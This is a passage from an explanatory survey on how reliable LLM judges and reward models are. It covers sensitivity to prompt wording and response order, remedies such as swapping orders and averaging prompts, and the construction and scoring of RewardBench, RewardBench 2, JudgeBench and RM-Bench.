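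Atla also tested only pairwise comparison, but later experiments found the largest effects of rewording in absolute scoring, which Atla's users prefer. As in Atla's main benchmark table, unreadable output may also explain some of the base model's lower accuracy, especially in a format such as JSON.

### JudgeSense

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied the third measure to 25 judges. Their benchmark has 880 items with human labels. They wrote five short instructions for each of four tasks, and each item receives two of them. For example, one factuality prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asks whether it is "accurate", and both request a one-word answer. The judge sees each version twice, so it gives four verdicts per item.

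| Task | Items | Verdict | Average loss from rewording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a news summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | 0.026 |
| Factuality of a statement | 250 | yes or no | 0.057 | 0.012 |
| Preference between two chatbot responses | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Relevance of two passages to a query | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | 0.010 |

A loss of 0.181 means rewording changed about 18 more scores per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. The losses on coherence and factuality are clearly above that level, but those on the other two tasks may not be. Because models from the same company may share weaknesses, the standard errors account for the judges coming from only eight companies.

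Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale, which gives a score more ways to change. When the researchers reduced the scores to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss for coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, still the largest of the four tasks. Most changes were by a single point. Changes that small may have little effect on an average of many scores, but if a user accepts only responses that score at least 4, a change from 4 to 3 turns an acceptance into a rejection.

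The judges were also bad at the coherence task to begin with. The most accurate one matched the experts' rounded average on 45% of summaries, while always answering "4" would have matched it on 35%. This test is strict because a score that is one point off counts as wrong.

Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded 11 of 98 results from their averages because the judge repeated its own verdict less than 90% of the time. Such results mislead, as they found when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent framework that sent items in batches of 50. On coherence, the framework cut the judge's repeat agreement from 0.998 to 0.684, and the loss from rewording fell from 0.206 to 0.124. The judge looked less sensitive to wording only because it was less consistent overall. With the excluded results put back, the average loss on coherence is 0.158.

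The researchers withdrew the first version of the study, posted in April 2026, after reviewers found serious errors. Its pairwise items always showed the better response first, and one factuality template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. The corrected version uses new items and shows each pair in both orders. Its main remaining weakness is that neither people nor an independent model checked whether the paired instructions ask for the same judgment. The prompts are all in English, and each is only a sentence or two long, so the results may not hold for a judge with a detailed rubric.

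### Small judges and the effect of size

Of the 25 judges, only Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (Selene Mini's base model) are known to have fewer than ten billion parameters. The table compares them with larger models from the same families. Each cell gives the agreement across wordings, followed in brackets by how far it falls below the agreement across repeats. An asterisk marks results that the researchers excluded because repeat agreement was low.

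| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 (0.060) | 0.560 (0.168*) | 0.870 (0.032) | 0.769 (0.065*) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.888 (0.042) | 0.576 (0.204*) | 0.932 (0.004) | 0.869 (0.050) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.952 (0.044) | 0.704 (0.272) | 0.952 (0.036) | 0.954 (0.027) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.884 (0.114) | 0.668 (0.332) | 0.896 (0.072) | 0.911 (0.058) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.952 (0.048) | 0.772 (0.220) | 0.890 (0.046) | 0.965 (0.015) |

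Llama 3.1 8B had the largest coherence loss of the 25 judges. Its scores never changed when the prompt stayed the same, but rewording the prompt changed its scores for a third of the summaries, which a self-consistency check alone would miss. Its losses on the two pairwise tasks were much smaller, at 0.072 and 0.058. Selene Mini wasn't tested, so the results don't show whether Atla's training reduced this sensitivity to wording.

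Agreement across wordings rises with size among the three Qwen3 models on all four tasks, from 0.769 to 0.954 on preference. Bellibatlu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that size doesn't predict stability, because the models' losses follow no consistent order. The smallest model is also less consistent when given the same prompt again, so the subtraction used to calculate the loss removes much of its instability as noise. Some of that noise comes from unreadable outputs, which made up 11% of Qwen3 8B's outputs on the preference task and which the researchers counted as disagreements. A user who rewords a prompt experiences all of these changes, whatever their cause, and would find the 32-billion-parameter model more stable.

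The Llama models also provide some evidence that larger judges lose less, since the 70-billion-parameter judge has smaller losses than the 8-billion-parameter one on every task. But it is also a newer release, which could explain part of the difference. Llama 4 Scout, which is newer and larger than both, lost 0.330 on coherence, almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter model.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much judges' scores change across three prompts. On a 100-point accuracy measure, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by less than one point. The scores of Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, changed by 5.7 points, as did those of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Averaged over all judges, the gap between the best and worst prompt was at most 1.5 points in English and 4.2 in Urdu.

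These results suggest that the strongest models are more stable than small ones, but that a somewhat larger open model isn't necessarily more stable.

### The Coin Flip study

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested whether changing the prompt template can change which response a judge usually prefers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two responses to each of ten questions. Each judge ran 20 times per question with each of two templates, and the response it chose most often with a template counted as its preference for that template. The preference differed between templates in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

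With so few cases, the 25% rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%, and even that is too narrow because both judges answered the same ten questions.

Chance could also explain some of the changes. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and ran this test without fixing the temperature at zero. If a judge preferred one response 55% of the time, whatever the template, two batches of 20 runs would favour different responses about 29% of the time. The study doesn't compare two batches with the same template, which would show how often the preferred response changed by chance. The second template also asked the judge to proceed step by step, so it changed more than the wording.

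The result shows that preferences between close responses can change when the template changes. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, and even weaker evidence for small open judges, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model.

### Second-order response laws and the quality of decisions

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) used more than a million judgments to study whether judges that are less sensitive to prompt changes make better decisions, which measuring sensitivity alone can't show.

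Two judges can have the same average verdicts and still behave differently. Suppose both choose response A half the time, but one chooses at random under every prompt, while the other always chooses A under half of the prompts and always B under the rest. Repeating one prompt reveals the first judge's randomness, but detecting the second judge's dependence on wording requires changing the prompt. A "second-order response law" describes how a judge's verdict probabilities vary from prompt to prompt, so it distinguishes these two judges.

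The researchers ran every prompt several times with the responses in both orders. They could then split the total disagreement, meaning the probability that two randomly chosen verdicts on the same item differ, into four parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{prompt}} + U_{\text{order}} + U_{\text{interaction}} + U_{\text{call}}$$

$U_{\text{prompt}}$ comes from the prompt's wording, and $U_{\text{order}}$ comes from which response appears first. $U_{\text{interaction}}$ arises when the effect of order depends on the wording, and $U_{\text{call}}$ is the random variation between identical runs. In the example above, both judges have a total of 0.5, which is all $U_{\text{call}}$ for the random judge and all $U_{\text{prompt}}$ for the other.

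With few repeats, some of the random variation looks like an effect of wording. If there are $K$ prompts and $R$ runs of each prompt in each order, the simple estimate of $U_{\text{prompt}}$ is too high by

$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

Correcting this error can change which judge appears less sensitive to wording. On one set of 50 items, the simple estimate of sensitivity was 0.025 for Qwen3.6 27B and 0.019 for Gemma 3 27B. After the correction, the estimates were 0.005 for Qwen and 0.018 for Gemma.

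The most useful experiment lowers the temperature, which is the standard advice for making a judge consistent. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 27B on 40 items under 48 prompt wordings. In separate runs, they used two wordings in both orders and combined the four verdicts into one decision.

| Qwen3.6 27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between identical runs | 0.354 | 0.006 |
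| Variation due to wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Variation due to order | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| Votes that end in a 2–2 tie | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Squared error of the votes against the correct answer | 0.485 | 0.341 |

At temperature zero, the judge almost always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, but the effect of wording was nearly five times as large. This is because, as in the earlier "yes" and "no" example, a slight preference that differs between wordings becomes a fixed verdict under each wording. A follow-up on 320 new items with 24 new wordings found the same increase. Gemma 4 31B also showed an increase, but a smaller one.

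Whether the decisions improved depended on the rule for ties. The votes were closer to the correct answers on average, and wrong decisions fell by 12.8 percentage points, but ties doubled. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points if a tie counts as no decision and rose by 8.0 points if a coin flip settles it. Both estimates have wide margins of error that include zero, but the 9.8-point difference between the two rules is more certain.

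A small calculation shows how a more predictable judge can make fewer correct decisions. Suppose a judge picks the better response 60% of the time in either order. In a vote of four, the better response gets at least three votes with probability

$$4 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4 + 0.6^4 \approx 0.48$$

Now suppose the judge always picks the better response when it comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second. Its average accuracy is still 60%. The better response always gets two votes, and it gets a third or fourth with probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The vote is tied the other 64% of the time. The result varies less than before, but fewer decisions are correct unless a coin flip settles the ties.

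All the judges in these temperature experiments have at least 27 billion parameters. The mechanism doesn't depend on size, so it probably applies to small judges too. Most of the tests of small judges described so far used temperature zero.

### The order of the two responses

Swapping the order of two responses doesn't change the question, so a reliable judge should choose the same response either way. Small judges often fail this test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Random guessing would be inconsistent half the time, so Llama's much higher rate means its verdicts must have depended mostly on position.

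Norman and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders and measured position bias as the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts that favored the first response. Of their 21 judges, Qwen3 8B was the most biased, at 19 percentage points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5. Most of the others were below 6 points.

Average position bias can hide changes in individual verdicts, just as average accuracy can. A judge that favours the first response on half the items and the second on the other half has no overall bias, but every verdict flips when the order changes. *Judging the Judges* reports a bias of at most 0.04 on controlled pairs, yet some models still reversed their verdicts often enough for a correction to help.

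Large judges also show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose between two summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS picked the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which is several times larger, did so in 53%.

Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how difficult the pairs are. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench items and 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench items. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% and 38.0%, respectively. The high rates for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B may therefore be partly due to difficult pairs, although Gemini judged the same pairs far more consistently.

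*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for most of these inconsistencies and matter least for ranking models, since either verdict is defensible when two responses are almost equally good. This objection is fair when the models differ clearly in quality, but less convincing when they are similarly good. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four strong models by the correctness of their answers, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third depending on the wording of the judge's prompt, although the ranking never changed on one set of conversations. Close verdicts also matter when someone uses them individually, for example as training data.

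### Remedies and their measured gains

The usual remedy for order effects is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* found that this raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. The gains for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and a Llama model were between 0.7 and 3.0 points and could be due to chance. The same method lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points on adversarial items from LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges can pick the response that better follows the instructions. One response was usually clearly better on these items, so turning conflicting verdicts into ties mostly discarded correct ones.

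A more detailed prompt can prevent some of the conflicts. When the same tests combined swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, fewer comparisons ended in ties. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, adding worked examples almost eliminated Qwen's sensitivity to wording, from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but raised the effect of order from 0.098 to 0.167.

Averaging over several wordings is the most direct remedy for prompt sensitivity. Subasic and colleagues compared one default prompt with different ways of combining five wordings. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with human scores.

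| Dataset | Default prompt | Average of five | Majority agreement only | Majority, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12. The larger gains in the fourth column are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed. For questions with more than two possible answers, that was only 59% of items, probably the easier ones. When the researchers used the average for the remaining items, most of the extra gain disappeared on two of the three datasets.

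Part of the improvement from averaging may also come from a finer scale, since an average of five whole-number scores can take values such as 3.4, which tends to raise a correlation. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with five runs of a single prompt. At a temperature near zero, however, those runs would have produced almost identical scores, so the different wordings probably contributed to the improvement.

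Using five wordings means running the judge five times. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, and ran the other wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. This cut the average number of runs from five to about two and kept 86% of the majority decisions. Running all five may be practical for a small judge, but the smallest judge in this experiment has 30 billion parameters, so the researchers did not measure the gain for one with 8 billion.

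Repeating the same prompt helps only with random variation. Yagubyan found that, at temperature 1, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and that it took 11 runs to match it 95% of the time.

Reading token probabilities avoids reducing each run to a single verdict. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The written verdicts conflict, but the average probability is 0.6, so A wins. TrustJudge, a method of this type, combines the probabilities from both orders. When Feng and colleagues applied it to 120 new items, it raised accuracy and removed the conflicts between orders. The prompt's wording still had a systematic effect of about 2.4 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Gemma, so a user would need more than one template to reduce it. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which are available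 to anyone who runs an open model locally but which many commercial services don't provide.

Taking a vote over several runs doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Feng and colleagues used earlier measurements to choose between a single run and a four-run vote for each of eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule. On 120 new items, choosing this way was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than always voting but only 0.9 points more accurate than always using a single run.

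## Reward-model benchmarks: how they are built and how small judges score

Atla tested Selene Mini's prompt formats on RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models. Companies use reward models to train chatbots. The reward model scores the chatbot's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. RewardBench also works for generative judges, because it only requires choosing the better of two responses. RewardBench and its successors are now standard tests for small judges, although most of their answer keys don't come from people comparing responses.

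### How RewardBench is built

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench because developers had been testing reward models on data left over from earlier training projects. The people who labelled those data often disagreed, which limited the models' accuracy to between 60 and 70%. For RewardBench, the researchers looked for pairs in which one response is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement.

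Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. A model gets the item right if it ranks the chosen response higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Comes from a strong model, or has a high rating from GPT-4 | Comes from a weaker model, or has a low rating from GPT-4 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Usually answers a slightly different instruction |
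| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct program, or human-written solution to a mathematics problem | Program with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

The four categories add up to 2,985 pairs. The paper's appendix gives 2,958, apparently with two digits swapped.

In the easiest Chat pairs, the chosen response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Other pairs come from two models whose responses are almost equally long on average, so a judge can't succeed just by preferring longer responses. The researchers built the MT-Bench pairs from GPT-4's ratings. They might pair a response rated 10 with one rated 1, while in Chat Hard they paired a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. They then read the MT-Bench pairs and threw out about 10% of the responses.

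In one item that passed this check, the task is to count how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph about the Amazon. The chosen response gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected response gives 1, 2 and 1. "Amazon" appears seven times, so both responses are wrong, though the chosen one is slightly closer.

Most of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, the instruction-following test mentioned earlier. In its "Neighbor" pairs, the rejected response was written for a closely related instruction, so it may be fluent and accurate but doesn't follow the instruction given.

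The Safety pairs test whether a judge recognizes when a model should refuse. If a user asks how to describe an assassination in a novel, for example, the chosen response gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses. For dangerous or offensive requests, the chosen response is a refusal from GPT-3.5 and the rejected one comes from a model without safety training.

### How RewardBench computes the total

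Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. Reasoning is the average of the mathematics score and the code score, although there are 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs. The original total also included a fifth category, "Prior Sets", with about 17,200 pairs from older datasets, at half weight:

$$\text{Total} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

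Many papers leave out Prior Sets and average the other four categories. GPT-4o scores 83.3 with Prior Sets and 84.65 without, and the second figure matches the 0.846 in Atla's table. Comparisons between papers can therefore be off by a point or more if only one of them includes Prior Sets.

Averaging by category also weights items unequally. One Chat pair affects the total more than five times as much as one code pair, even though the Chat pairs are the easiest in the benchmark.

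### Small judges on RewardBench

The scores below date from 2024 and January 2025. The ArmoRM scores are averages of the four category scores that Lambert and colleagues report, and the rest come from *Atla Selene Mini*.

| Model | Parameters | Type | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | Scalar | 0.908 |
| Selene Mini | 8 billion | Generative | 0.891 |
| Skywork-Critic | 8 billion | Generative | 0.890 |
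| SFR-Judge | 8 billion | Generative | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | not public | Generative | 0.846 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not public | Generative | 0.801 |
| GLIDER | 3.8 billion | Generative | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Selene Mini's base model) | 8 billion | Generative | 0.750 |
| Flow Judge | 3.8 billion | Generative | 0.728 |
| Prometheus 2 | 7 billion | Generative | 0.720 |

Selene Mini scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-4o, a gap too large to be explained by chance. It led Skywork-Critic and SFR-Judge, which have the same base model, by at most 0.4 points. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so the benchmark can't show which of these three judges is best. ArmoRM, the scalar reward model that Atla used to filter its training data, scored higher than all four models.

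General models have since matched many of these judges. *Beyond Rubrics* reports a score of 84.0 for Qwen3-8B, about the same as GPT-4o's score in the table.

### Where small judges fail

Atla published only an overall score for Selene Mini, but Prometheus 2 has results by category. The table splits Reasoning into its two halves. The code scores are averages over six programming languages.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
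|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 85.5 | 49.1 | 78.7 | 86.2 | 66.7 |
| ArmoRM 8B (scalar) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 98.7 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 72.5 | 97.3 |

Prometheus 2 scored no better than chance on Chat Hard overall. It was right on 77.5% of the ordinary LLMBar pairs but only 26.9% of the Neighbor pairs, where it usually chose the response to the wrong question. Llama 3 8B, which wasn't trained as a judge, got 22.0% of the Neighbor pairs right. Guessing would get about 50%, so something about the rejected responses, perhaps their polish, led both judges to prefer them.

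Larger models made the same mistake, so size is not the main reason for it. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 28.7% on the Neighbor pairs and GPT-3.5 scored 14.9%, while ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 67.9%.

Prometheus 2 was more clearly weak on code. It picked the correct program in about two thirds of pairs, where the two programs often differ by only one or two tokens, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. In Safety, Prometheus 2 preferred a refusal on 29% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. It preferred the harmful response in 37% of the pairs from Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, but GPT-4o did so more often, in 42%.

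Prometheus 2 beats GPT-4o by almost 14 points in the mathematics column, but this may not mean that it judges mathematics better. A person wrote every correct solution and a language model wrote every wrong one, so a model that recognises human writing can pick the right answer without following the argument. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project with only 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on the same pairs and about 60% on code, yet such a small model is unlikely to check competition mathematics better than GPT-4o. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in Reasoning may contain misleading cues of this kind.

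### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

| Domain | Prompts | Right response | How the researchers set the label |
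|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as a rubric requires | GPT-4o applied the rubric, then a manual check |
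| Focus | 495 | Answers the user's question | Wrong responses answer a reworded question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | The researchers wrote the items with help from AI |

In a Focus item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong responses instead discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. In a Math item, the user gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80°, and the wrong responses call it obtuse, two of them on the grounds that 80° is more than 90°.

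Apart from spot checks, the Factuality labels depend entirely on other models. The researchers generated some responses normally and told models to insert subtle mistakes into others. In a question about cricket, one wrong response includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. The researchers dropped about 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which response was the most accurate. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed cases that a careful expert might have settled. Reward models had more difficulty detecting naturally occurring errors than inserted ones, and slightly more than half of the items use inserted errors.

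For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a judge would have to decide whether a poor response that obeys the constraint is better than an excellent one that ignores it, and that question has no objective answer.

RewardBench 2 also tested whether reward models favour text from the model they were built on. Reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and showed a slight preference of this kind. The benchmark therefore uses responses from 20 models, so that reward models built on any one of them gain little advantage.

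### The Ties score and the 20-point drop

The Ties domain tests whether a model treats equally good answers alike. If the user asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both right and "brown" is wrong. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer gets a higher score than every wrong one. The other part compares the gap between right and wrong answers with the spread among the right ones:

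$$\min_{c} r_c - \max_{w} r_w \;>\; \max_{c} r_c - \min_{c} r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is the score of a right answer and $r_w$ the score of a wrong one. A model that gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.6 and "brown" 3.4 ranks the answers correctly but fails this condition, because red's lead over green (0.4) is larger than green's lead over brown (0.2). A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to favour red more strongly than to avoid mistakes.

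The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new format could explain much of that drop. Suppose a reward model ranks the right response above a wrong one 89% of the time. If its mistakes on the three wrong responses were independent, it would rank the right response first with probability

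$$0.89^3 \approx 0.70$$

That is a loss of 19 points even if the questions are no harder. In practice the loss would be smaller, because all three comparisons use the same score for the right response and so their mistakes overlap. Harder questions probably account for the rest of the drop, but the lower scores alone aren't enough to tell how much harder they are.

### Scalar and generative models on RewardBench 2

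An 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model from the company Skywork led the 2025 table, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Type | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
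| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | Scalar | 75.5 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 92.2 | 96.6 | 67.4 |
| Malik and colleagues' reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 72.8 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |

This is strong evidence that a small model can rank responses well, but there is little evidence here about small generative judges, which write their verdicts. The table of top models includes none, and the smallest generative model of known size in it has 70 billion parameters.

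The two small generative judges from *Beyond Rubrics*, Rubric-ARM (60.8) and Qwen3-8B (60.6), scored more than 23 points below the Skywork model. Prompt differences could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Even the reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is also Selene Mini's base model, scored 12 points higher than the two judges.

Training data probably explain part of the scalar models' success. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base on different preference datasets. On Focus, the best model trained on Tulu data scored 71.3 and the best trained on Skywork data scored 93.7. On Factuality, the order was reversed, with 74.3 for Tulu data and 62.9 for Skywork data. A high score therefore depends heavily on whether the training data resemble the test. Without Focus, the Skywork model's overall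 lead over Gemini shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.0. Gemini is 12 points ahead on Math.

The test procedure also suits scalar models better than generative ones. Scalar models score each response to many decimal places, so they almost never produce a tie. Malik and colleagues tested generative models in two ways and reported the better result. In one, the model picks the best of four responses. In the other, it rates each response from 1 to 10 and often gives several the same rating. If the right response ties for the top rating with one wrong response, the model gets half a point, and if all four tie, it gets a quarter. Commercial providers' safety filters may also have blocked some of the Safety prompts, which would lower their models' scores for reasons unrelated to judgment.

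RewardBench 2 also doesn't test whether a judge can apply criteria supplied by the user, which is the main reason to choose a generative judge. An ordinary scalar reward model learns one standard of quality in training and applies it to every response. A hospital that wants to check whether a summary mentions every allergy needs a model that can apply that criterion, and a high score on the Focus subset doesn't show that a model can.

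Larger scalar models scored only moderately higher. Malik and colleagues' reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.1, which is 3.3 points more than the 8-billion-parameter version.

### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one when both look convincing. The researchers sampled several GPT-4o responses to each of a set of difficult questions with known answers, and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. Each of the 350 pairs therefore contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model in much the same style. The pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

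The labels come from answer keys and from programs that run the code. A response can fail these automatic checks just because of its format, so GPT-4o-mini also checked each response. The researchers removed any response on which the two checks disagreed.

Generative judges evaluate each pair in both orders and get no credit if their two verdicts conflict. A judge that guesses at random each time would therefore score only 25%, whereas a scalar model that guesses would score 50%. Published comparisons often overlook this difference. *JudgeBench* describes most of the trained judges as worse than random because they score below 50%.

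A simple model makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose a judge recognises the right answer on a share $s$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

$$A_{\text{scalar}} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{generative}} = s + \frac{1-s}{4}$$

The last column of the table solves these equations for $s$.

| Model | Type | Score | Score from guessing | Estimated share recognised |
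|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8B | Scalar | 62.3% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 56.6% | 25% | 42% |
| Skywork judge, 8B | Generative | 53.4% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Generative | 40.9% | 25% | 21% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Generative | 34.9% | 25% | 13% |

Skywork's reward model scored almost nine points higher than its generative judge, but by this estimate the judge identified more of the right answers. The estimate assumes that guesses in the two orders are independent. If the same plausible mistake misleads a judge in both orders, its score from guessing is closer to 50%, and the reward model identified more right answers. The raw scores therefore don't show which type is better.

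Newer results have the same problem. Norman and colleagues reported a score of 64.5% for Qwen3 8B on a test where random guessing would score 50%, so the result doesn't show that this judge outperforms GPT-4o.

Four of the five scalar models in the study scored exactly 50% on coding, the same as guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, judged every coding pair correctly at its highest setting, and 80.9% of pairs overall. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6% of the underlying problems when asked directly, and the other three models compared also scored fairly similarly on the two tasks. A small judge is therefore likely to struggle with questions it couldn't answer itself, unless someone gives it the correct answer.

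Scores also depend on which model wrote the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged 64.3% of the pairs written by GPT-4o, but only 44.8% of a second set made from its own responses.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer a correct response to a better-looking wrong one. The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response. Human annotators checked the facts in the chat responses, while answer keys and automatic tests supplied the labels for mathematics and code.

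In one example, about the physics thought experiment Schrödinger's cat, the right response says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one differs only in saying "entanglement" instead. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a clause about the "paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66.

To measure this effect, the benchmark includes each response in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and lists. It compares every correct version with every incorrect version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In the three "normal" ones, the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones, the incorrect response is more elaborate. A model that always chose the more elaborate response would score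 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

| Scalar reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

Skywork's model had the highest average in the study but scored 42 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. Its accuracy on the hard ones was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it usually preferred a well-presented wrong answer to a plain right one. A model with more than 40 times as many parameters was less sensitive to style, but its average was no higher.

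The study's main table contains no generative judges, so it can't show whether writing a critique first would keep a small judge from favouring longer responses. Generative judges, like scalar models, can have this bias.

### Benchmark labels and human judgment

None of these benchmarks used physicians, lawyers or financial analysts to label the responses. People wrote or checked many of the items, but the checks were usually to confirm that a response contained a planned error or matched a known answer. A judge can do well on such items without being able to assess professional advice. For example, Selene Mini's accuracy on RewardBench was well above its average agreement with the medical and financial labels.

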